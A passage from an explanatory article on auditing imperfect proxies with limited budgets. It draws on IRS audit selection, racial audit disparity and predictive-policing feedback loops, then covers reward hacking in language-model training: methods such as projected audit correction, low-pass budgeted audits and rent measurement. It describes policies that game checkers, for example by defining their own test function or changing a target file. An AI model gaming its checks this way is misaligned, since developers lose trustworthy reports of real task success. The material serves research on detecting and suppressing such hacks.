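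DIF is trained on audits from the National Research Program (NRP), not on operational audits. For the NRP, the IRS sorts returns into groups by income and credits claimed, then draws some at random from every group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an operational audit usually covers a few suspicious items. The IRS also uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people underreport and how much it pays out by mistake. But many of these audits fall on people who did nothing wrong. In Henderson and colleagues' simulations, 53% of randomly chosen audits changed the tax owed by less than $200.

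### What flagged cases can't show

If the IRS trained DIF on operational audits alone, the system would learn which returns are wrong among those that already looked suspicious. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because a decision about a case determines whether anyone learns the truth about it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the problem in terms of probabilities. Let X be the recorded features of a case, Y the truth, and D = 1 if someone checks the case. The developer wants P(Y | X), but the verdicts provide P(Y | X, D = 1).

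Suppose a classifier flags 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs, and 60 of those are bad. The 900 it did not flag include another 45 bad ones. An auditor who checks only flagged outputs will find that the classifier's flags are right 60% of the time, but will find none of the 45 bad outputs it missed. Moderators have the same problem when their review screens show only flagged posts. If the auditor also checks a random tenth of the unflagged outputs, they can estimate how many bad ones the classifier missed.

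| | Outputs | Audited | Bad outputs found | Each one stands for | Estimated bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 90 | 4.5 on average | 10 | 45 |

The estimated total is 105 bad outputs, of which the classifier caught 60, or 57%.

Developers sometimes assume that every unchecked case is fine. Retraining on that assumption would teach the classifier that its 45 misses were correct. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) gives a medical example. Doctors test women for heart disease too rarely, so a model that counts untested patients as healthy may recommend even fewer tests for women.

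De-Arteaga and colleagues defend a narrower version of the assumption, in which the developer accepts experts' judgment as the label for types of cases they almost always dismiss. That can be sensible when the experts are reliable, but it is of little use for auditing a proxy, because the audit is meant to test whether the proxy's confident dismissals are right.

### When weighting works

The factor of 10 in the table is an inverse-propensity weight, like the one that corrected the training signal in the first section. The general formula, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, is

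estimated total = sum over audited cases of yᵢ / pᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if case i is bad and 0 if it is good, and pᵢ is the chance that it got an audit. A bad case adds 1/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1.

Any single estimate can still be far off. If the auditor selects each case independently, the variance is

sum over all cases of yᵢ² (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ

At an audit rate of one in ten, each of the 45 missed outputs adds 9 to the variance, and the estimate of 45 has a typical error of about 20. At one in a hundred, each adds 99, and the typical error is about 67. Even the sample of 90 in the table is small. About 92% of the time, it would contain two to eight bad outputs, which would put the estimated share of bad outputs caught between 43% and 75%.

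If pᵢ is zero for some type of case, no weight can make up for it. Strict thresholds often cause this, as when a hospital tests every patient with certain symptoms and nobody else.

Weighting also needs the right probabilities, so the developer has to know what the selection depended on. If examiners choose returns by income and claimed deductions, and both are in the data, the developer can work out how often they audit each kind of return and weight accordingly. But suppose 100 returns look identical on paper, and an examiner audits the 20 that neighbours have phoned in tips about. Of those, 16 are wrong, compared with 8 of the other 80. With no record of the tips, the chance of an audit appears to be 20% for all 100 returns. Each error found then counts five times, giving an estimate of 80 wrong returns when the true number is 24. Collecting more verdicts in the same way would not correct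 the estimate.

One partial remedy is to compare examiners. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, analyse cases assigned to different decision-makers roughly at random. Suppose a strict examiner audits 30% of assigned returns and finds errors in 9% of all those assigned, while a lenient one audits 10% and finds errors in 5%. The strict examiner audits an extra 20% of returns and finds errors in an extra 4%, so the error rate among the extra audits is 20%. That is the error rate for all returns only if the returns that only one examiner would audit are typical, an assumption Chen, Li and Mao call overly strong. Without that assumption, the verdicts show only that between 9% and 79% of returns contain errors.

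A developer who already has a batch of targeted verdicts can still use some of them. Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021), in *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, calculate which cases to add and which to set aside so that, among cases with similar backgrounds, the chance of an audit no longer depends on the proxy's output. Suppose auditors have checked 50 of 100 flagged outputs and none of 900 unflagged ones. Checking 90 of the unflagged outputs and setting aside 40 of the old verdicts leaves a tenth of each group in the sample. The method assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced the original choice of cases.

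### Recovering tax and measuring it with the same audits

The IRS runs its random and operational audits separately. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated NRP returns from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, since the IRS already knew the correct tax for each. In each simulated year, a selector chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results a year later. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted how much tax each audit would recover. The first two years' audits were random, to provide initial training data.

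Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, makes risky returns more likely to get an audit without making the choice certain:

1. The model predicts the tax that an audit of each return would recover.
2. A formula converts the predictions into risk scores. One setting controls how strongly it favours the riskiest returns.
3. The method groups returns with similar scores into bins.
4. It picks a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, then picks a return at random from that bin.
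5. After the audits, it weights each result by one over the return's chance of selection.

The table shows results from 20 repetitions, each on a different subset of the data. "Bias" is how far the estimate of mean underreporting was from the true value on average, and "spread" is how much the estimate varied between repetitions.

| How the selector chose | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits with little or no change |
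|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with a bonus for uncertainty | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| 90% highest predictions, 10% random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimating from the random 10% only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, lower-variance setting | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
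| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most tax, though its lead over every method except fully random selection was small enough that chance could explain it. It also biased the population estimate, which the first three methods made by applying the model to every return. Making a tenth of the audits random cut that bias from 16.4% to 6.1%.

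Adaptive bin sampling removed nearly all the bias but produced noisy estimates. Its typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 25%, compared with 19% for choosing only the highest predictions and 10% for the 90/10 mix. A developer who needs one good estimate might therefore prefer the mix. The argument for adaptive bin sampling is that a developer can calculate the size of the noise and reduce it with more audits, whereas a model's bias may persist and takes an independent random sample to measure. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public agencies.

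The simulation's setup was favorable to the selector that picked returns with high predictions. The simulation started with two years of random audits and then checked roughly one return in twenty, a much larger share than the IRS can check.

### Racial disparity and the choice of target

Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to investigate a different failure, racial disparity in who gets audited. The IRS does not record race, so they used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. They then calculated the difference in audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other likely to overstate it, and checked that reasoning against North Carolina voter records, which include race. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

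Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS chose most of these audits automatically. To find out why the choices differed by race, the researchers simulated other selection rules that audited the same overall share of EITC claimants. They needed to know what audits would have found on returns the IRS had not selected, so they used the EITC claims among 71,878 random audits for 2010 to 2014. The table uses the lower estimate of the disparity.

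| How the rule ranks EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the audit rules targeted reversed the racial disparity. Rules aimed at overclaimed credits select far more people who wrongly claimed a child, an error more common among Black claimants. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from business owners who hid income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Ranking by predicted overclaims also produced a larger disparity than ranking by actual ones, so the prediction model added to the gap. The simulation can only approximate the IRS's real selection rules, which are secret, but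 it came close to the actual audit rates.

Checking only the selected returns would not have exposed the problem. The simulated rule looks accurate if judged only by whether it finds overclaims, because 85.5% of the returns it chose for predicted overclaims did contain one. But those returns understated tax by $5,952 on average, compared with $10,164 for returns chosen by predicted total underreporting. Switching targets also has a drawback, because audits of business income take more time and skill.

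IRS commissioner Danny Werfel told senators in 2023 that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it audits Black taxpayers disproportionately, the Journal of Accountancy reported. In a later letter, he wrote that internal work had confirmed the general findings and that the agency had made its first changes to how it selects Earned Income Tax Credit cases. He also said the IRS had acted to "dramatically reduce" the number of these audits (Fortune, 2024). According to a Treasury Department (2024) advisory subcommittee, the IRS used to take a fixed number of cases from a stream of filings that changed during the season, but now selects whichever cases look most productive at the time.

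The random audits that made the study possible have become scarcer. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report from the US Government Accountability Office, shows that the NRP sample fell from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to 4,000 for 2021. Only 1,500 of those 4,000 came from a draw in which every return had a chance of selection, and the IRS chose the rest for their likely tax yield. The IRS is exploring whether operational audits can make up for the smaller sample, but using them would bring back selective labels unless it can account for how it chose which returns to audit.

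Audit verdicts can be wrong even when returns are selected at random, because examiners miss some errors. The IRS adjusts its estimates for these missed errors, and GAO reports that the adjustment raises estimated individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

Some newer IRS models make little use of audit verdicts. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes models that look for unusual relationships between entries on current returns, though an unusual return may be correct. In a pilot, audits selected by one such model recovered more tax per hour, but more of them ended with no change. TIGTA recommended feeding audit results back into the models. It also suggested looking at productive issues that examiners had added themselves,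 which could reveal some of what a model missed. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing.

### How retraining can run away

Feeding audit results back can make selection bias worse if the data include only the problems that auditors found. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent neighbourhood A and black balls represent neighbourhood B. Each day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour, which makes future patrols there more likely.

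Suppose patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B about 52% of the time. In the urn, B's share instead approaches 100%. If a is the share of red balls, then on any day

chance of adding a red ball = a × 0.10

chance of adding a black ball = (1 − a) × 0.11

If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, B gains balls slightly faster. The officer then visits B more often, finds more crime there and adds still more black balls. Even with identical crime rates, the urn has no tendency to return to an even split. If it starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in A is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

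The correction is to draw a second ball after finding a crime, and add a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. The chances become

red: a × 0.10 × (1 − a)

black: (1 − a) × 0.11 × a

Both contain a(1 − a), so new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11, whatever the current mix. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police would omit 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B from the data. Inverse-propensity weighting achieves the same balance without discarding anything, by weighting each crime in inverse proportion to its neighbourhood's share of patrols.

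Ensign and colleagues also simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods using estimates of drug use. Patrols proportional to drug use would have sent 57% of officers to the neighbourhood with more of it, but the uncorrected urn sent all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents reduced this distortion but did not remove it. The corrected urn settled near 57%. The correction assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate in both places, so it may fail if officers notice offences more readily in one of them.

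The urn model produces a runaway feedback loop because it doesn't record patrols that found nothing. Henderson and colleagues' selector learned from both productive and unproductive audits, which helps explain why choosing the cases with the highest predictions did not reduce the tax it recovered. Retraining a classifier only on confirmed bad outputs, or labeling every unchecked output good, is closer to the urn model.

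### Auditing only the highest-scoring or least certain outputs

A reward model's highest-scoring outputs are a sensible place to look for hacks, because training pushes the policy towards them. But auditing only these outputs misses good outputs that the reward model scores too low, and nearly all the resulting corrections will be downward. The error rate among the audited outputs is also a poor guide to the error rate among the rest.

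Auditing the least certain outputs misses confident mistakes, and it can also waste effort on cases that more verdicts will not make easier to predict. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, the bonus for uncertainty led to more audits of people with high incomes, whose returns were harder to predict, but did not recover more tax. The bias in the population estimate stayed at about 15%.

A developer can use targeted audits to find errors and set aside a random quota to estimate how common they are. Every output needs some chance of selection, and the developer should record that chance when drawing the sample, because reconstructing it later may be impossible. The 10% quota in the tax experiment is a reasonable starting point, but the number of random audits matters more than their share of the budget. If 300 random audits of unflagged outputs find nothing wrong, as many as 1% of those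 outputs could still be bad, or 10,000 in a million. Dividing the audits is harder while the policy is still training, because its outputs change in response to the verdicts.

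## Spending a limited audit budget during training

Unlike in the tax simulations, where an audit did not change the next year's returns, an audit during training affects later answers, because its verdict changes the policy that writes them. Two 2026 experiments use verdicts to correct the policy's update at each training step and leave the proxy unchanged. Moya and colleagues turn verdicts into a correction meant to reduce hacks without losing correct answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, work out which answers to audit when the budget covers only about a third of them. Both teams use a stricter program in place of a human auditor and assume its verdicts are right.

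### Why training logs can't replace audits

The first section described a proof by Moya and colleagues that a training log looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks. Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help a developer find them from the log. For any labelling of the accepted answers as correct or hacked, the checker would accept the same answers if every label were swapped, so training would run identically and produce the same log. A monitor that reads only the log would therefore make the same guess about a given answer under both labellings, and it would be wrong under one of them.

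The same swap applies to methods that try to reduce hacks without identifying them. Any change to training that makes hacks rarer under one labelling makes correct answers rarer under the other, so no rule that uses only the log can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers.

This limit applies to the KL penalty too. Suppose training starts from the reference model and raises acceptance by 30 percentage points. With a penalty coefficient of 1, Moya and colleagues' bounds allow the share of hacks to change by at most 39 points, but with a coefficient of 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it rules nothing out. If the policy has become more accurate than the starting model, the penalty makes it less accurate by pulling it back.

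The proofs concern guarantees that hold no matter which accepted answers are correct, so a monitor with some knowledge of the task can still catch hacks. In the digit-replacement task, for example, a program that applied the rules itself would catch every hack, but it would be doing the same check as an auditor.

### When hacks gain on correct answers

Training against a faulty checker can still improve a policy, since correct answers earn reward too. Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which hacks gain ground. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the changes to the policy's weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. With very small, exact training steps, q grows exactly when

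(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that replace rejected answers with correct ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, in which case learning the task works against hacking. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacking can reinforce itself once it is established.

The team tested this in a simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each, small enough to calculate every gradient exactly. In the main set-up, the first term started at −1 and the second at 4q, so the tipping point was a hacked share of 25%. When hacks started at 10% of accepted answers, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. When the researchers changed only the features of the rejected answers, so that the first term started at −3, correctness no longer fell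 in the 30% case.

A growing share of hacks among accepted answers doesn't always mean fewer correct answers. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers and 20% of those are hacks, so 48% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 70%, the share of correct answers rises to 52.5% if 25% of accepted answers are hacks, but falls to 45.5% if 35% are.

### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues' method, projected audit correction, adds a second step to each training update:

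1. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the checker accepts or rejects each one.
2. The auditor checks each accepted answer with a known probability, such as one in four.
3. The method estimates h, the change in weights that raises the probability of hacks fastest. Each audited hack contributes the change that would make that answer more likely, divided by its chance of an audit, as in inverse-propensity weighting. Other answers contribute nothing.
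4. From the checker's rewards, it estimates g, the change that raises acceptance fastest.
5. It removes the part of h that points along g, leaving v = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g.
6. It takes the ordinary training step, then a further step in the direction −v.

The projection in step 5 protects correct answers. Hacks often share features with them, so a step straight against hacks can suppress both. For example, a policy might have only two weights. Raising the first by one unit adds 4 points to the share of hacks and 6 to the share of correct answers. Raising the second by one unit adds 2 points to hacks and subtracts 2 from correct answers. A step straight against hacks lowers the first weight by 2 units for every unit it lowers the second, which reduces both shares by 10 points. Only the first weight affects total acceptance, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Lowering the second weight by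 one unit then reduces hacks by 2 points and increases correct answers by 2.

The exchange is one for one because every accepted answer is either correct or a hack. If the correction leaves total acceptance unchanged, any fall in hacks has to appear as a rise in correct answers. The ordinary training step still pushes towards hacks, however, so the correction has to be stronger. With λ as its strength, hacks become rarer if

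λ‖v‖² > g · h

The team tested the method on the digit-replacement task, using Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model. Each run lasted 20 rounds and produced 320 answers. The stand-in auditor compared all twelve digits of the final answer with the correct ones, not just the last two. The table gives averages over five runs and includes a version that skips the projection.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
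|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Not projected, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Not projected, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

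Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 verdicts per run, compared with 293 for a full audit, and gave nearly the same result. Results varied by several points between runs, so the small differences between audit rates mean little.

The policy improved faster with the projection but did not end up with a better final result. After five rounds with full audits, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. Most of the benefit came from the verdicts and from a correction at least as long as the ordinary training step. It also helped that the model already answered correctly 30.5% of the time at the start, since suppressing hacks would do less for a model that rarely found the right answer.

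Moya and colleagues assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. Without that assumption, total correctness can fall even when correct answers replace hacks one for one among accepted answers. Suppose 40% of answers are correct and accepted, 20% are hacks, 20% are correct but rejected because of their format, and the rest are wrong and rejected. After training, 55% are correct and accepted, 5% are hacks, and no correct answers use the rejected format. Acceptance is still 60% and hacks have fallen by 15 points, but total correctness has dropped from 60% to 55%.

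The proof also assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy writes. Random audits of a quarter of the answers worked in the test because every accepted answer had a chance of selection, so the sample pointed in roughly the right direction. Auditing only a fixed set of answers is riskier. In a simulation with a small neural network, the auditor saw only answers from a set chosen in advance. Hacks stayed common when that set was small and nearly disappeared when it was large.

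### How an answer's siblings change its reward

Li and colleagues correct the reward itself instead of adding a second step. How much this achieves depends on a feature of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that Moya's team also used. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

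Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The same reward can therefore have a strong effect, a weak one or none, depending on the other answers in the group.

A group of 16 answers to a programming problem might contain four hacks and twelve failures. Each hack passes the checker and earns 3.5 points, and each failure earns 0.5. The table shows what happens if an auditor catches all four hacks and the developer changes the reward for those hacks.

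| Reward for each hack | Group mean | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.25 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −0.25 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

The obvious correction is to treat a caught hack like any other failure and give it 0.5. But then all 16 answers have the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Hacks in unaudited groups, meanwhile, still get a positive push. Li and colleagues instead use a reflected penalty, which puts the hack as far below the failure reward as it had been above it:

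reflected reward = 2 × failure reward − pass reward = 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5

In a group where every pass is a hack, this exactly reverses the push.

In a test on LeetCode programming problems, the reward given to caught hacks had a large effect on how often the model hacked. Auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left 46% of answers as hacks late in training when caught hacks received a reward of 0.5, but only 0.04% when they received −2.5. Auditing eight random groups with the 0.5 reward did no worse, at 42%. These were single runs, but auditing every passing answer over three runs showed the same pattern, with hacks making up between 1.4% and 21.1% of late answers at a reward of 0.5 and none at −2.5.

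### Auditing groups with few passes first

Even with the reflected penalty, training can still reinforce hacks when audits are random. If the auditor checks a third of groups like the one above, each hack gets −1.68 a third of the time and +1.68 otherwise. The average is +0.56, so hacks keep becoming more common. With this penalty, random audits would have to cover more than half of such groups to make the average negative.

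Li and colleagues get more from each audit by choosing groups in which few answers passed. A lone hack among 15 failures has an advantage of +3.75, more than twice that of a hack in a group of four. If 12 of the 16 answers are hacks, each has an advantage of only +0.56. Catching any hack takes one audit, but catching a lone hack reverses a much larger advantage.

Suppose a batch has three groups of 16 answers, in which every pass is a hack.

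| Hacks in the group | Advantage of each hack | Total push, not audited | Total push, audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.56 | +5.12 | −5.12 |
| 4 | +1.68 | +6.71 | −6.71 |
| 12 | +0.56 | +6.71 | −6.71 |

The budget covers six of the 18 passes. That is enough to audit the groups with two and four hacks, which brings the total push on hacks to −5.12. If the auditor instead checks each group with a probability of one third, the expected number of audits is also six, but the expected total push is +6.18.

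The full method, low-pass budgeted audits, audits whole groups in each batch, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it reaches the budget. If the next group is too large for the remaining budget, the method audits it with a probability set so that the expected amount of auditing matches the budget. Li and colleagues prove that, when the policy is held fixed, this order minimises the total push on hacks among methods that audit whole groups, choose them only by their number of passes and apply one fixed penalty. The proof requires that an audit be no more valuable in a group with more passes. This condition would fail if nearly all the passes in groups with few passes were correct and hacks were concentrated in groups with many.

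The main test used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode problems. A flaw in the grader let an answer define its own test function, which the grader then ran. Each problem's real test suite stood in for the auditor. Training ran for 40 steps from a checkpoint at which 24% of answers were already hacks, with enough budget to audit a third of the passing answers. All the audited runs used the −2.5 penalty. The ranges cover three runs of each method, but there was only one run without audits.

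| Which answers the auditor checked | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Random single answers | 45.6% to 55.8% |
| Random whole groups | 36.3% to 51.7% |
| Groups with fewest passes first | 0% to 0.16% |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many audits as either random method. The audit budget is a fraction of the passing answers, so the number of audits fell as hacks disappeared. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of these audits found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. Groups with few passes often come from hard problems, where a pass is more likely to be a hack.

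The share of correct answers was about the same with either choice of groups, roughly a third to two-fifths, so on these problems hacks mostly replaced failures. But under random group audits, 84% to 95% of all answers defined their own tests, including nearly all the correct ones. A developer who tracked only correctness would have missed this.

In Countdown-Code, another coding environment, a 3-billion-parameter model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and can cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. In one run with an audit budget of 28% of the passes, low-pass audits reduced hacking to 0.08%, whereas random group audits left it at 50%. Here the policy trained with random group audits was also 5.3 percentage points less accurate on new problems.

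This method would be hard to run with human auditors. The LeetCode runs needed about 34 verdicts per step, and a step took about three minutes, so people could not keep up without long pauses in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in auditors were cheap enough to check everything, so they limited the budget by choice.

The method also makes some mistaken verdicts damaging. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem for the first time, in one answer out of 16. That answer should get +3.75, but an auditor who wrongly calls it a hack turns this into −3.75. Low-pass auditing checks such groups first.

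### Why unbiased weighting did worse

Full audits are the natural benchmark, and weighted random audits can match them on average. For Countdown-Code, where a pass earns 1.2 and the reflected reward is −0.8, Li and colleagues gave each hack caught in a 28% random sample a reward of

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94

The uncaught hacks keep 1.2, so the average reward for a hack is −0.8, as under a full audit.

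A second method, from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman's 2026 blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, applies the weights to whole groups and corrects the advantages instead of the rewards. When the auditor checks a group, the method calculates how much the verdicts would change each advantage and divides that change by the chance of an audit.

Both methods suppressed hacking almost completely but produced less accurate policies. The table compares their accuracy on new Countdown-Code problems with that of low-pass auditing.

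| Method | Share of passes audited | Accuracy compared with low-pass auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting single answers | about 28% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
| Weighting whole groups | about 28% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| Weighting whole groups, with more audits where fewer answers passed | about 28% | 1.2 points lower (one run) |
| Full audit | 100% | between 2.1 points higher and 2.2 points lower |

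The weighted methods aim for the same average update as a full audit, which did about as well as low-pass auditing. That target was therefore sound, and the weighted methods' weaker performance must have come from noise in estimating the update or from how they distributed their audits.

The noise can be large. In a Countdown-Code group of eight answers, where four are hacks and four fail, each hack has an advantage of −0.94 under a full audit with the reflected penalty. With group weighting at a 28% audit rate, each hack gets −5.75 if the auditor checks the group and +0.94 if not. The average is still −0.94, but no single update is close to it. A low-pass audit never produces an advantage as extreme as −5.75, because it doesn't scale up its corrections. Its updates are steadier but somewhat biased, since groups with many passes may never get an audit.

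Li and colleagues did not determine which part of the noise lowers accuracy. Changing the distribution of audits recovered most of the lost accuracy in the one run where they tested it. However, they set that run's audit probabilities using 5,250 separate audited passes, which they did not count in its budget of about 1,500. On LeetCode, group weighting did about as well as low-pass auditing, but this is weak evidence for group weighting because accuracy there barely changed even when hacking was widespread.

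Weighting single answers has a further problem when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. One extreme reward also raises the standard deviation, so the advantage can't fall below a fixed limit, which is −2.47 in a group of eight. Suppose the auditor catches one of the four hacks in the group above and gives it a reward of −5.94. Its advantage is −2.42, but each of the three uncaught hacks gets +0.59. Averaged over how many of the four the auditor catches, the hacks' total advantage is +0.13, compared with −3.74 under a full audit. Li and colleagues therefore left out the division when they tested this method. In a run that kept it, hacks still made up 19% of answers late in training, compared with 0.8% without the division.

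Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman recommend nearly the opposite order of auditing. According to Li and colleagues, this study used fixed records of coding agents' attempts, without training a policy, and checked groups with *more* passes first to reduce the noise in its estimates. A group with many passes has more rewards that could be wrong, which may be why it adds more noise. Low-pass auditing aims instead to reverse the strongest pushes towards hacking. The two orders don't always conflict, because when Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce noise in Countdown-Code, those probabilities were also higher for groups with fewer passes. A developer using either rule should first check a sample of complete groups to see where the hacks are.

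Projected audit correction did badly in the same environment. In a single run with random audits at the same rate, hacking rose to 65%, and without the projection it was still 15%. Li and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, whereas Moya's team had trained only a small set of added weights. The original method wrecked the policy within one step in this setup, so Li and colleagues had to adapt it. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of the original method, but it shows that success on the digit task doesn't automatically carry over. One likely reason for the poor result is that the checker's reward stays unchanged, so every ordinary training step still reinforces hacks that the correction has to undo.

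Low-pass auditing could be made more efficient. A version that was told in advance which answers were hacks, and audited the groups where a correction would change most, reached the same accuracy with 648 audits instead of 1,403. Developers don't have that information, but a lightweight predictor of where hacks are likely might achieve part of the reduction.

### Where the theory stopped predicting

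Researchers can estimate the total push on hacks before a training run begins. Li and colleagues collected answers to about 1,000 prompts from each run's starting model and calculated the total under the planned audit method. They predicted that hacks would fall below 2% of answers if the total was negative and make up at least 10% if it was positive. They were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance. The other three of those 16 ended between 2% and 10%. The record is good, but many of the runs used similar methods in the same two environments, and the team did not compare its predictions with a simpler rule.

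Only the sign of the total push on hacks was useful. Li and colleagues also designed a method that could audit part of a group, which made this total more negative than low-pass auditing did. But in a LeetCode trial with a budget of a fifth of the passes, the method ended with more hacking, at 48% compared with 31%. The researchers could not establish which of two factors explained the result. The total omits pushes on other answers, which also affect hacks through shared weights, and partial audits add noise because chance decides which of several similar hacks gets the penalty.

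Low-pass auditing itself failed in that trial, which started from step 120 of an unaudited run. With the same budget, starting from step 80 had cut hacking to below 0.3% in both runs. A budget of a tenth was too small even from step 80. Waiting another 40 steps to start auditing may therefore have made the problem much harder to fix, although the later start was tested only once.

The calculation also applies to only one point in training, and hacks can move to other groups as training continues. When caught hacks earned 0.5 instead of −2.5, hacking spread, and the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to more than 80%. By then, the groups with the fewest passes, which the auditor was checking, contained no more hacks than randomly chosen groups.

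## Audit rates, fines and learning to avoid the audit rule

Li and colleagues varied which answers the auditor checked and how much a caught hack lost. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether it is better to check often and fine lightly or to check rarely and fine heavily. They also looked for signs that a policy learns to avoid the rule that triggers an audit. They use terms from the economics of regulation, in which the policy is a firm and the reward model is the regulator that decides what the firm earns for each kind of answer. "Rent" is income from exploiting the rules rather than from producing something of value.

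### Measuring rent

The researchers define the rent in an answer as

rent = proxy score − true score

The proxy score comes from a reward model with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models stand in for the auditor, and the average of their scores is the true score. The unit for both the proxy and true scores is one standard deviation among the starting models' answers.

To measure how much of a training run's progress is rent, the researchers calculate a capture index:

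capture index = 1 − (gain in true score / gain in proxy score)

If training raises the proxy score by 2 points and the true score by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the proxy gain is rent. An index above 1 means true quality fell.

Wang and colleagues trained two small policies, built on Qwen and Llama, against a Qwen and a Llama reward model, with three 600-step runs for each pairing. By the end, rent made up 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score. The true score levelled off rather than collapsing as it had in Wolf and colleagues' first round. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. In one run, the true score peaked at step 370 while the proxy score kept climbing.

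Sharing a base model with its reward model gave a policy no extra leverage. The amount of training data for the reward model mattered far more. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers instead of training a policy, the capture index averaged 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. This is a reason for developers to consider adding verdicts to the reward model's training data as well as using them for fines.

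### Equal accuracy, opposite faults

The Qwen and Llama reward models each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly, because the researchers had matched their accuracy by giving the Qwen model less data. Even so, the policies trained with them learned opposite faults. The researchers asked the policies about 300 things that do not exist, such as studies, laws and towns, and also asked them 300 ordinary factual questions.

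| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting model) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | None (starting model) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

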